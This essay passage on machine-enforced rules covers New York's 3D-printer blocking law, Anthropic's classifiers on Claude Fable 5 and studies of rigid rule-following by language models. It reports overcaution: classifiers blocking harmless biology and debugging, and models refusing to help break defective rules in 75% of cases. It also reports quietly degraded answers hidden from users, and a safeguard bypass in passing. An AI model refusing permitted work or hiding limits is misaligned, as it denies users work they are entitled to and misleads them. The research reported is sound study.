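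New York did much better on openness, because it published its demand in a statute and gave people a chance to oppose it. But in July 2026 a group of American prosecutors took a quieter route, writing to three large printer manufacturers to ask them to adopt blocking technology, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026). If the companies agree, they could introduce blocking without any working group, finding of feasibility or published standard.

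### What the vote settled and what it left open

New Yorkers argued about the law's principle, penalties and exemptions before it passed. EFF's *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) reports that hundreds of EFF supporters and 3D printing enthusiasts contacted their representatives. Lawmakers dropped a requirement that all printers be sold face to face, and reduced proposed felony charges for storing or sharing gun files to misdemeanours. They also added the exemption for gunsmiths, which the April version lacked.

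Debate was limited because the measure was part of the state budget. Legislators who opposed only the printer rules could not vote against them separately. The NRA complained about this "all-or-nothing budget bill", according to the Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*.

The bill leaves out much of what will matter to a printer's owner, and EFF remarked that legislators had "passed a vibe". It doesn't specify how similar to a gun part an object can be before it is blocked, whether the check happens inside the printer or on a company's server, or whether a refusal has to come with a reason.

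Legislatures often leave details to an agency, as Congress did with the seat-belt interlock standard. The officials who wrote that standard produced a text that anyone could read, and it specified even the four inches of belt. New York's Division will also produce a text, normally after notice and comment, so the public should get a second chance to object. But a performance standard will probably set results, such as the share of test files that an algorithm must catch. Two algorithms could both meet it even if one blocked the wall hanger and the other allowed it. Each manufacturer's software, rather than any official, would then set the final limits on which shapes New Yorkers can print.

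The Division must restrict access to the library, and for good reason, since publishing it would hand out gun designs. But this means the owner of a blocked printer can't look up what her design supposedly resembled. The Division can also add new files without announcing them.

Barros Farrar reports a fear that the list will expand beyond guns to include protest whistles or fan art of popular characters. The law doesn't authorize the Division to add those, but a later legislature could, and every new printer would already have the blocking technology.

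### The five questions

Nobody has yet written the code that will enforce the rule, and programmers at the printer companies or their suppliers will probably write it. ABC7 New York reports that printer manufacturers helped craft the law, and EFF fears that established companies will dominate the working group as well. The law does not require the group to meet in public.

**Will the people affected be able to see the rule?** They will see a refusal, but perhaps nothing else. Outsiders could still learn much by testing the printers, as Perel and Elkin-Koren did with upload filters. A tester can measure false positives with just a large collection of designs for hooks, pipes and brackets. Measuring how many gun parts the algorithm misses requires gun files, which New York now restricts. California's law is more helpful because it protects people from civil liability if they distribute such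 files solely to develop or test blocking technology.

The working group can postpone New York's entire ban, and the attorney general can authorise a sale to a gunsmith, but neither can allow a print that the algorithm has wrongly blocked.

Opponents have so far relied mainly on lobbying. Gun-rights groups sued New York in August, but over a ban on Glock pistols that Hochul had also signed in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gun rights groups sue New York over Glock ban*. Opponents could use O'Connor's ruling to challenge the printer law, since he also found that the federal regulation burdened a constitutional right to make guns for personal use. A court may find the practical objections easier to judge once someone can show it a harmless object that a printer blocked.

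Lobbying changed New York's bill within a few months, and California's bill lost most of its content in six months. Once the printers are on sale, there is no guarantee that changes will come as quickly. A manufacturer could correct a false positive overnight with a software update, but New York's law sets no deadline for corrections.

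## The safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Nobody has yet built the algorithm that New York wants for its printers, but a comparable check already screens requests to an AI model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5. It was the most capable model the company had offered to the public, and it was good enough at hacking and biology to help criminals as well as researchers. Anthropic therefore released it with safety classifiers, which act as an AI gatekeeper because a request must pass them before Fable 5 can answer. Anthropic also supplies the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to organisations it has vetted.

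### What happens to a request

The biology classifier works in four steps, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes:

1. **Rules.** Staff write a "constitution", a collection of rules about which content to allow and which to block. It is separate from the better-known document of that name, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have.
2. **Training.** They prepare examples based on those rules and use them to train a smaller AI model, the classifier.
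3. **Check.** The classifier reads what the user asks and what Fable 5 writes.
4. **Fallback.** If the classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead. At the launch this was Claude Opus 4.8, and by August biology questions went to its successor, Opus 5.

The launch classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. According to Anthropic, users would get a notice every time a request fell back, and they would still get an answer rather than being blocked outright.

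Colorado's programmers had to turn each welfare rule into explicit instructions. Staff write the classifiers' rules in English instead, and training determines where the line between allowed and blocked requests falls. The classifiers can therefore handle wording that their makers never foresaw, but reading the constitution won't show exactly where the line is. The only way to find out is to try requests. Researchers have begun to test experimentally how rigidly language models apply written rules.

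For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a long list of what the classifiers should do, in four categories. They should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing, where a company hires people to break into its own systems to find weaknesses. They allow much of the "low-risk dual use" category, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but block a large part of it. They should allow benign uses, such as debugging.

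Penetration testers use the same techniques as criminal hackers, and Anthropic accepts that the difference lies in who is doing the work and who authorised it. A classifier can't establish either from the text of a conversation, because a user can falsely claim to have a client's permission. Grimmelmann had noticed this limit in any system that makes decisions immediately.

### Why Anthropic blocks harmless questions

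Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that it thinks are very likely benign. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin larger on Fable 5 than on any earlier model. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost every biology query.

Dangerous biology and useful biology can look alike. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Someone planning a weapon can present the work as ordinary research, and Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give such a person significant help not available elsewhere.

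The other reason is the difference in cost between the two kinds of mistake. If *p* is the chance that a request is dangerous, a simple rule is to block it when

p × harm if it gets through > cost of blocking it wrongly

Suppose a dangerous answer does $10 million of harm on average, and a student who loses an answer loses $1 worth of time. The rule then blocks any request with more than a one in ten million chance of being dangerous, which would rule out a great many questions about viruses. If the person asking is developing a drug and a blocked answer costs her $5,000 worth of work, the threshold rises to one in 2,000. These figures are invented, but the right margin does depend on what a false positive costs, and the classifier cannot identify who is asking. Anthropic bears only part of the harm from either kind of error. It may lose a frustrated student's subscription, but the student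 loses the time, and an epidemic would kill people with no connection to the company.

The margin also gives some protection against people who try to defeat the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a narrow bypass will often reach only the requests in the margin, which are probably harmless. Finally, a broad classifier was quicker to build. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Part of the reason for blocking harmless questions was therefore commercial, though customers in other fields also got the model sooner.

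At launch, the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. Like YouTube's low dispute rate, this average hides a lot. An accountant might never see a fallback, while a biologist could get one for nearly every question.

### Complaints that went nowhere, and complaints that worked in a day

Users had been objecting to Anthropic's filters for months. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 complaints about wrongly blocked requests, posted in April 2026 on GitHub, where programmers report faults in Anthropic's coding tool. Blocked requests included ordinary software work, structural biology and cybersecurity teaching exercises. Some users were blocked despite having an exemption for security work.

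People who reached Claude through another company's product were worse off. In a thread titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* on the forum for Cursor, a coding tool, a user reported that the filter had made Cursor unusable. The reply was that Cursor only passed on Anthropic's refusals, that there were indeed many false positives on legitimate code, and that the user could try a different model. Two months later Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broader blocking, so the April complaints evidently hadn't persuaded it that it was being too cautious.

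A complaint in June about a restriction that gave users no notice went very differently. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which sets out safety information. If someone asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Anthropic's safeguards quietly made the answer worse. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

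A user could easily have mistaken the weak answer for the best Fable 5 could do, just as patients in Lessig's abortion example could misread their doctors' silence.

Researchers noticed the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the case that AI companies used safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hampering others who tried to do the same. His objection is hard to dismiss because Anthropic wrote the rule and competes with some of the people it restricted.

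Anthropic apologised on 10 June, a day after the launch, and promised to make the restriction visible. According to its explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. A hidden one can be much narrower and so catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives with a visible restriction, but a user who sees one can object to it or take the question elsewhere. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, which it did not do.

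### The Commerce Department steps in

Two days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and get the model to find software flaws. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary about it. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the White House had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused. Anthropic considered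 the problem minor, and later found in tests that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could identify the same flaws.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national-security grounds. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. EchoStar's recorders were still working when Zittrain warned about remote shutdowns, but Fable 5 stopped on the day of the order.

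Foreign users had no vote in the country that gave the order. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch", according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The phrase fits this case better than the drunk-driving law, because here the government had caused a working product to shut down.

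The government first restored access to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, who could use Mythos 5 from 26 June. Fortune (2026) notes that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The department lifted the whole order on 30 June. In return, Sobhan reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

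Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of attempts. Government researchers tested it and agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. But it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement inconvenienced programmers who had no part in the dispute. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that some of this work would temporarily go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's published list of benign uses that the classifiers are not supposed to block includes debugging.

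Anthropic relaxed the rule in September with Fable 5.1, which anyone could use to find software vulnerabilities but not to write code that exploits them. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less in an average session with Anthropic's coding tool. Officials may have overreacted in June. It is also possible that by September so many other models could find the same flaws that blocking Fable protected nobody. That explanation fits Anthropic's statement that it judges this kind of risk by what other widely available models can do.

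### The August rewrite

Anthropic changed the biology rules more carefully. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new examples and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic released the new version on 7 August. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* called it a careful bet.

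In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier caused about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks than the old one. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a blood test or explain a symptom, and doctors got more help with clinical questions.

Anthropic has described the 85% fall in two ways. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The second description is narrower and could be true even if the classifier had hardly changed for professional scientists. In neither case did Anthropic report the share of blocked requests that were harmless, which is the number that matters most to a user. YouTube, by comparison, publishes how many people dispute its claims and how many win.

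Customers' complaints probably contributed to the rewrite, but Anthropic had said on launch day that it hoped to narrow the biology rules as soon as it could. The rewrite also didn't help the people most affected by blocked answers. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

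Anthropic still held this position in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the public model keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and directs professionals to apply for Mythos. So Anthropic has narrowed the classifiers for ordinary users, and handles most of the hard professional cases by checking who is asking rather than what they ask.

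### Applying for permission

Anthropic runs one verification programme for security work and another for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Defensive work, such as analysing malware | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
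| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a paid account and government photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. To qualify for the higher tiers, a small penetration-testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also supply a client reference, contract or test report from the past twelve months, with confidential details removed. A firm that opened six months ago can't meet these conditions, but it could qualify another way, such as through a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw.

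Anthropic's approval system establishes in advance who the user is and whether her employer authorises such work, so the classifier doesn't have to guess from one conversation. It is also far quicker than the American process for copyright exemptions. But each approval covers only one applicant and gives the next one no ruling to rely on, whereas a copyright exemption covers everyone in the same position.

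The application process is a weak appeal route. Anthropic emails its decision, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but the same company judges the second application. Applicants can't edit or cancel a submitted application. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, so it decides both what happened and what to do about it. For Specialized Access, it reviews every applicant in depth with the US government. A foreign electricity company that wants this tier must therefore satisfy a government that isn't accountable to voters in the company's own country.

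The programme also reviews people rather than individual blocks. A novelist whose question about poison falls back to Opus needs someone to look at the question, not a licence for biology research. For an earlier model, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* told wrongly blocked users to contact support, mainly so that the company could improve the filter. For Fable 5's cybersecurity rules, Anthropic published an email address for feedback, but it planned round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting bypasses. That difference is reasonable if one missed attack could be catastrophic, but it means Anthropic learns much faster when the classifiers block too little than when they block too much.

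Life scientists had to wait for a programme of their own. At the launch in June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get access within weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government, but told other researchers in biology and chemistry that they would still be limited to its Opus models. By November organisations could apply. Anthropic also made a few individual concessions. It offered grants for research on rare diseases and said that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might get an exemption.

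### Who could get the rules changed

The changes to Fable's safeguards in 2026 came at very different speeds:

| Source of pressure | What changed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism by AI researchers | Anthropic promised to make its hidden limits visible | 1 day |
| The Commerce Department's order | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | 18 days |
| Complaints, expert advice and Anthropic's own plans | Fewer blocks on everyday biology | 59 days |
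| Demand from professional biologists | First participants in an access programme | About 3 months |

The AI researchers succeeded so quickly partly because they asked for a small change. Anthropic only had to add a notice, and it kept the restriction. The researchers also had large audiences, and the company had just filed to go public. Wealthy households had a similar advantage in Fresno. The programmers who filed reports on GitHub in April had a better-documented grievance but much less influence.

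State pressure came nearly as fast and made the rule stricter. That might be expected, since officials will be blamed if a model helps someone attack a power grid, while hardly anyone will blame them for a failed debugging session. Customers mostly push the other way, because they notice when the classifier blocks them but can't see the attacks it prevents.

Several groups had no real way to be heard. Foreign users lost access in June because of a dispute between an American company and the American government. People on the free plan can't join the security programme, and freelance penetration testers can apply only for its lowest tier. The public, the people a biological weapon would kill, also had no say. The government can claim to represent them, but it negotiated the June settlement in private and represents only Americans.

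### Could a government rewrite the rules?

Anthropic wants binding rules for the whole industry, which would put more of these decisions in public hands, but American law may limit what those rules can require. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that the First Amendment protects much of what AI companies write in the documents that describe their models' values. For example, Anthropic's constitution for Claude almost entirely forbids white lies, while OpenAI's equivalent permits some, and each position expresses what the company believes. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, and McMullan and Frazier think a law that forced a political value into an AI constitution would fail for similar reasons. To defend such a law, the government would have to prove that it was narrowly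 designed to serve a compelling interest.

McMullan and Frazier also consider the reply that such a document is just a set of machine instructions written in English. Courts give less protection to what a program does than to what a person says. They reject the reply for provisions that express values but accept that it has some force for practical ones, such as a warning that the model isn't a lawyer. They note that a manual explaining how to use a chainsaw reveals little about its maker's beliefs.

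Their argument about constitutions that shape a model's character applies less well to the rules behind Fable's classifiers. A rule that sends toxicology questions to Opus 5 is closer to the chainsaw manual than to a statement about honesty. Courts have also treated national security as a compelling interest, and Anthropic itself says its model could help people make weapons. A court might well uphold a carefully drafted law requiring companies to block certain biology requests.

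The Commerce Department didn't need such a law. It restricted who could use the product and left Anthropic to write a classifier that would satisfy the department. McMullan and Frazier expect courts to tolerate rules about conduct more than rules about text, so the order might have survived a challenge. But officials influenced the rule the classifier applied without publishing one of their own, which is close to the indirect regulation that worried Lessig. A statute would have taken longer, but users could have read it and argued about it before it took effect.

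The government could also help users without editing anything. McMullan and Frazier think it could probably require companies to disclose their AI constitutions, since the law allows it to demand purely factual information. If that requirement extended to classifiers, outsiders could compare the written rules with what the classifiers block.

### The five questions

Anthropic's staff wrote the classifiers' rules with advice from experts. The company admits responsibility for the rules and has even apologised. Training set the exact line between what the classifiers block and what they allow, so no individual programmer chose it. The government also has a growing role. Anthropic has promised designated officials early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards so that they can test both before release.

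Once Anthropic had given up its hidden limits, the people affected could see each block. They could also read a fairly detailed list of the rules for cybersecurity. This is much more than Colorado's welfare recipients had. But the list describes what Anthropic intends the classifiers to do, so a programmer who reads that debugging is allowed can still have her debugging session sent to Opus. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers may change.

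Nobody can waive the rule for a single request to Fable. Anthropic does have discretion to approve a person for Mythos or exempt a research project, but the person has to ask in advance and the company decides alone.

Users challenged the classifiers by complaining, applying for access and switching to other models. Switching distinguishes this case from the welfare cases, because a programmer can use a competitor's model the same afternoon, whereas Colorado had only one office that issued food stamps. The risk of losing users gives Anthropic a commercial reason to reduce false positives. Switching works less well if governments press every company to block the same things, and some of the companies that propose stronger AI gatekeepers would want that uniformity.

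Change took one day for the hidden limits and about two months for everyday biology, both faster than almost any correction to copyright filters or welfare software. Scientists who work on viruses and toxins waited about three months before Anthropic admitted the first of them, and in November Fable still sent their questions to a weaker model.

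## Experiments on how rigidly language models apply rules

Anthropic's staff wrote the rules for Fable 5's classifiers in English, but the classifiers still sent harmless debugging to a weaker model. A human reviewer with the same rules could have decided that nobody meant them for the programmer whose request she was reviewing. The argument that built-in rules escape politics depends on machines being unable to make that judgment. Since 2025, several research teams have tested language models on cases in which a sensible official might make an exception.

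### Is a trained model code?

Lessig and Grimmelmann mostly had in mind programs in which a person had written out every step. A language model learns from examples, so some scholars doubt that "code is law" describes it well. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) applies Lessig's idea to medical AI but reports two limits that legal scholars have found in the idea. A model's answers are partly random, so the same input can produce different outputs, and AI systems can keep changing after release.

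Neither randomness nor change over time gives a model discretion. A parking officer who decides each ticket by tossing a coin lets some drivers off, but without considering their reasons. Anthropic's biology classifier became less strict in August because the company retrained it, much as a programmer would rewrite a program.

A more serious difference is that a language model can interpret a rule. Suppose a park sign bans vehicles and a parent arrives with a child in a motorised wheelchair. A gate that detects motors keeps the child out. A language model can consider whether whoever wrote the sign had wheelchairs in mind. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that judges need some discretion because nobody can specify in advance what to do in every situation. The programs Grimmelmann described could not exercise that discretion, but a model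 may be able to. Even so, a model might conclude that the sign wasn't meant to ban wheelchairs and still keep the gate closed.

### Requests for help with breaking bad rules

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. They used one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to write 1,290 messages in which somebody asks for help with breaking a rule. The messages cover 19 kinds of authority, from national governments and armies to landlords and online platforms. Each rule is in one of five conditions, and the examples of defective rules and exceptions come from the study's definitions:

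- **Sound rule.** A legitimate authority applies a reasonable rule fairly, and the user has no special reason to break it. A model should decline to help, so these cases were the control group.
- **No authority.** A flight attendant orders a passenger to delete photos that the airline allows.
- **Bad content.** A town makes residents sort their recycling into five categories, then sends all of it to the same landfill.
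- **Unfair application.** A platform removes a creator's videos without explanation but leaves identical ones up.
- **Justified exception.** A traveller with a flight in two hours climbs through a friend's window to fetch a passport.

The researchers sent the messages to 18 configurations of models from seven families. Some configurations differed only in whether the model's step-by-step reasoning was on or off. GPT-5.4 then classified the answers without information about which model had written each one.

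Models gave usable help in 24.6% of the cases with a defective rule and refused in the other 75.4%. They helped in only 4.2% of the cases with a sound rule, so they did react to the difference. Danger explains some of the refusals. An automated check flagged 57% of the defective-rule cases because a helpful answer would need hazardous knowledge, such as how to break into a computer system. Models still refused in 59.6% of the unflagged cases. These figures imply that they refused in about 87% of the flagged ones.

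In 57.5% of the defective-rule cases, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, and more than half of the refusals included this discussion. For example, a model might conclude that a landlord had no right to impose a rule but still refuse to help the tenant get around it. The 57.5% figure is probably too high, because human reviewers who checked 200 answers found that GPT-5.4 credited models with this kind of reasoning too readily. The reviewers and GPT-5.4 agreed closely on whether the model had helped.

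The models differed widely. A small version of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% of the defective-rule requests, while xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58.0%. Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to the full GPT-5.4, which helped with 9.7% of these requests when it reasoned first and 9.9% when it didn't.

Grok 4 helped people break 33.5% of the sound rules, so its willingness to help break bad ones isn't clear evidence of good judgment. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it doesn't distinguish just rules from unjust ones and only refuses less. That is a little harsh, because Grok 4 helped break bad rules about 24 percentage points more often than sound ones, slightly more than the average gap of 20. But if people sent it equal numbers of both kinds of request, Grok 4 would help break about six sound rules for every ten bad ones, while the average model would help break fewer than two. Gemini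 and Claude did best overall, though no model both often helped break bad rules and firmly refused to help break sound ones.

Some of the refusals may have been reasonable. They include answers that sympathised with the user and suggested a lawyer, which may be good advice for a tenant who risks eviction. A model also has only the user's side of the story. The researchers removed cases in which the facts were unclear, but a real tenant may leave out something important. They also removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, so the study can't show how models handle rules that people seriously disagree about.

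Refusing to advise people also restricts them much less than blocking what they do. The tenant can still ask a neighbour, and the parent can still push the wheelchair past the sign. Pattison and colleagues worry about a slower effect. People have long shared ways round bad rules in public forums, and if they ask models in private instead, this shared knowledge will stop growing. They may also lose a place to find out that others have the same grievance, which is often how political challenges start.

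A gatekeeper that behaved the same way would cause harm immediately, because it would block people from going ahead. But the study didn't use the models as gatekeepers, and it gave them no instructions beyond the user's message. A company running a gatekeeper would tell it which rules to enforce and how strictly.

### Models as judges

Legal scholars have tested models in a role closer to a gatekeeper's. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's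 decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model less rigid. Tech.co's *Study* reports that they taught it legal realism, the theory that social and emotional factors outside the law influence rulings. They also urged it to think about justice more broadly and told it outright to treat sympathetic defendants differently, but the model kept following precedent.

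Eric Posner and Shivam Saran argued that human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They took the fact that GPT-4o decided like a student as a clue that it was the worse judge. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, greatly enjoyed that part of the study. The comparison is funny, but it is a weak argument because it assumes that experience makes judges better rather than just more willing to indulge their sympathies. A column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* interpreted the result as a sign of either human fallibility or superior wisdom.

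Sympathy is also an odd test of discretion. Whether a war criminal seems likeable has little to do with whether a court convicted him correctly, so a model that ignores his likeability may simply be fair. By contrast, the reason a woman is speeding to the emergency room is directly relevant to whether she deserves a fine. The failed prompts are more worrying than the lack of sympathy, because they suggest that a model may apply rules rigidly even when the people running it want it to be flexible.

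In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case concerned a passenger hurt in a car accident while getting a lift from a friend. The court had to decide which state's law applied. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges' decisions were inconsistent, and some contained factual or legal errors, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

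GPT-5's perfect score reflects Posner and Saran's decision to count every departure from the law as an error, although they acknowledged that a judge who applies a standard may be using the discretion it gives her. GPT-5 was reliable where the law had an answer, and that reliability would have helped Colorado's welfare recipients. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 would notice that a legally correct answer was unjust.

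### Law or justice, on request

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the tension between applying a legal rule and doing justice in the particular case. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when the researchers told them to follow the law, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. If the same thing happened with the driver on her way to hospital, a model told to follow the law would fine her, like the West Point programs that followed the letter of the law. A model told to decide by what was just would let her off, but it might also excuse a driver with a touching story about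 a missed birthday party.

Smaller changes to the instructions had less effect. Requiring the models to give reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less formalistic, but they remained far more rigid than people. This may help explain why Posner and Saran's prompts failed on GPT-4o. Those prompts encouraged the model to judge an appeal more humanely, whereas Katz and Zamir told it to decide on a different basis.

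The models also varied much less than people from one decision to the next. This is usually an advantage. The Florida drivers who missed out on a police officer's favour would presumably have preferred an officer who treated everyone alike. In sentencing, where judges have a great deal of discretion, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that properly prompted models stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. So a model can imitate how a typical judge uses discretion, but if judges are on average too harsh, the model will be too harsh as well.

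Consistency has a drawback where people reasonably disagree. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers varied much less than people's, though the typical model answer often fell within the human range. Police officers, for example, would disagree about how fast someone can reasonably drive in fog. A driver ticketed by a strict officer can hope for a more lenient judge. If the same model handled both the ticket and the appeal, the driver would probably get the same judgment both times.

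### Results on real criminal cases

The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments are old, and newer ones do better when researchers give them more information. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries for *JusticeAxis* and tested models on half of them. Each model received the evidence, the background, the possible statutes and comparable precedents, and had to produce a judgment.

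For each case, law professors and practising lawyers prepared three judgments. One recorded the court's decision, one applied the statute rigidly whatever the circumstances, and one argued from the story without proper legal grounds. Tu and colleagues then measured which of the three each model's outcome most resembled.

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
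|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

The first four are commercial models. When they got a case wrong, they tended to give the statute's default outcome, while the three models with downloadable weights more often relied on grounds that the record didn't support. The commercial models made few errors, so the pattern among them is uncertain. GPT-5.6 got only eight cases wrong, seven of them by being too rigid. Gemini's twelve errors split seven to five, which could easily be chance.

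These results are good evidence that a language model can do more than recite the statute. A model given the whole file usually reached an outcome close to the court's. The scores may be somewhat too high, though, because recordings of all these cases were public. A model could have recognised some cases from its training even though Tu and colleagues changed the names and withheld the outcomes.

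Tu and colleagues also improved Qwen3.8-27B without retraining it. Their system used separate AI agents to establish each element of the offence, then supplied lessons about how courts had responded to similar circumstances. The share of its outcomes closest to the court's rose from 54.7% to 85.2%. Without these lessons, its errors shifted towards the statutory default. This suggests that tested lessons from earlier cases can reduce rigidity where appeals for sympathy fail.

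### Leniency that nobody chose

Models can also be unpredictable. The law professor Jonathan Choi reworded five questions of legal interpretation 2,000 times each, where an earlier study had tried only 20 rewordings per question. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that he found models unreliable when the wording of the prompt changed, and that different models varied in different ways. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) examines proposals to ask models what a term in a contract or statute means, and concludes that models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

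Choi's result and the consistency that Katz and Zamir found can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A clerk might always give the same answer to the same form, but a different answer if the applicant writes "automobile" instead of "car". Submitting the same form twice would make him look perfectly consistent. The questions also differed, since GPT-5's perfect score came from a case with a clear legal answer, while questions of interpretation often have no clear answer.

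Sensitivity to wording is a poor substitute for discretion, because a model may reject a good reason that is badly phrased and accept a bad one after enough rephrasing. As with Wu's radar detectors, this favours people who know how the system works.

The length of the rulebook also matters. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models check 500 conversations between people and AI systems against 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published guidance for its own models. Each model judged every rule twice, once alone and once as part of the full list.

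In one conversation, a user asked whether a ten-year-old could safely take melatonin to sleep. The AI system replied that it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when it was given all 57 rules. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, using the full list made a statistically significant difference, almost always making the model less likely to find a violation. One of these rules forbids an AI model from pursuing goals other than those people gave it, and all six models were less likely to find it broken when they had the full list.

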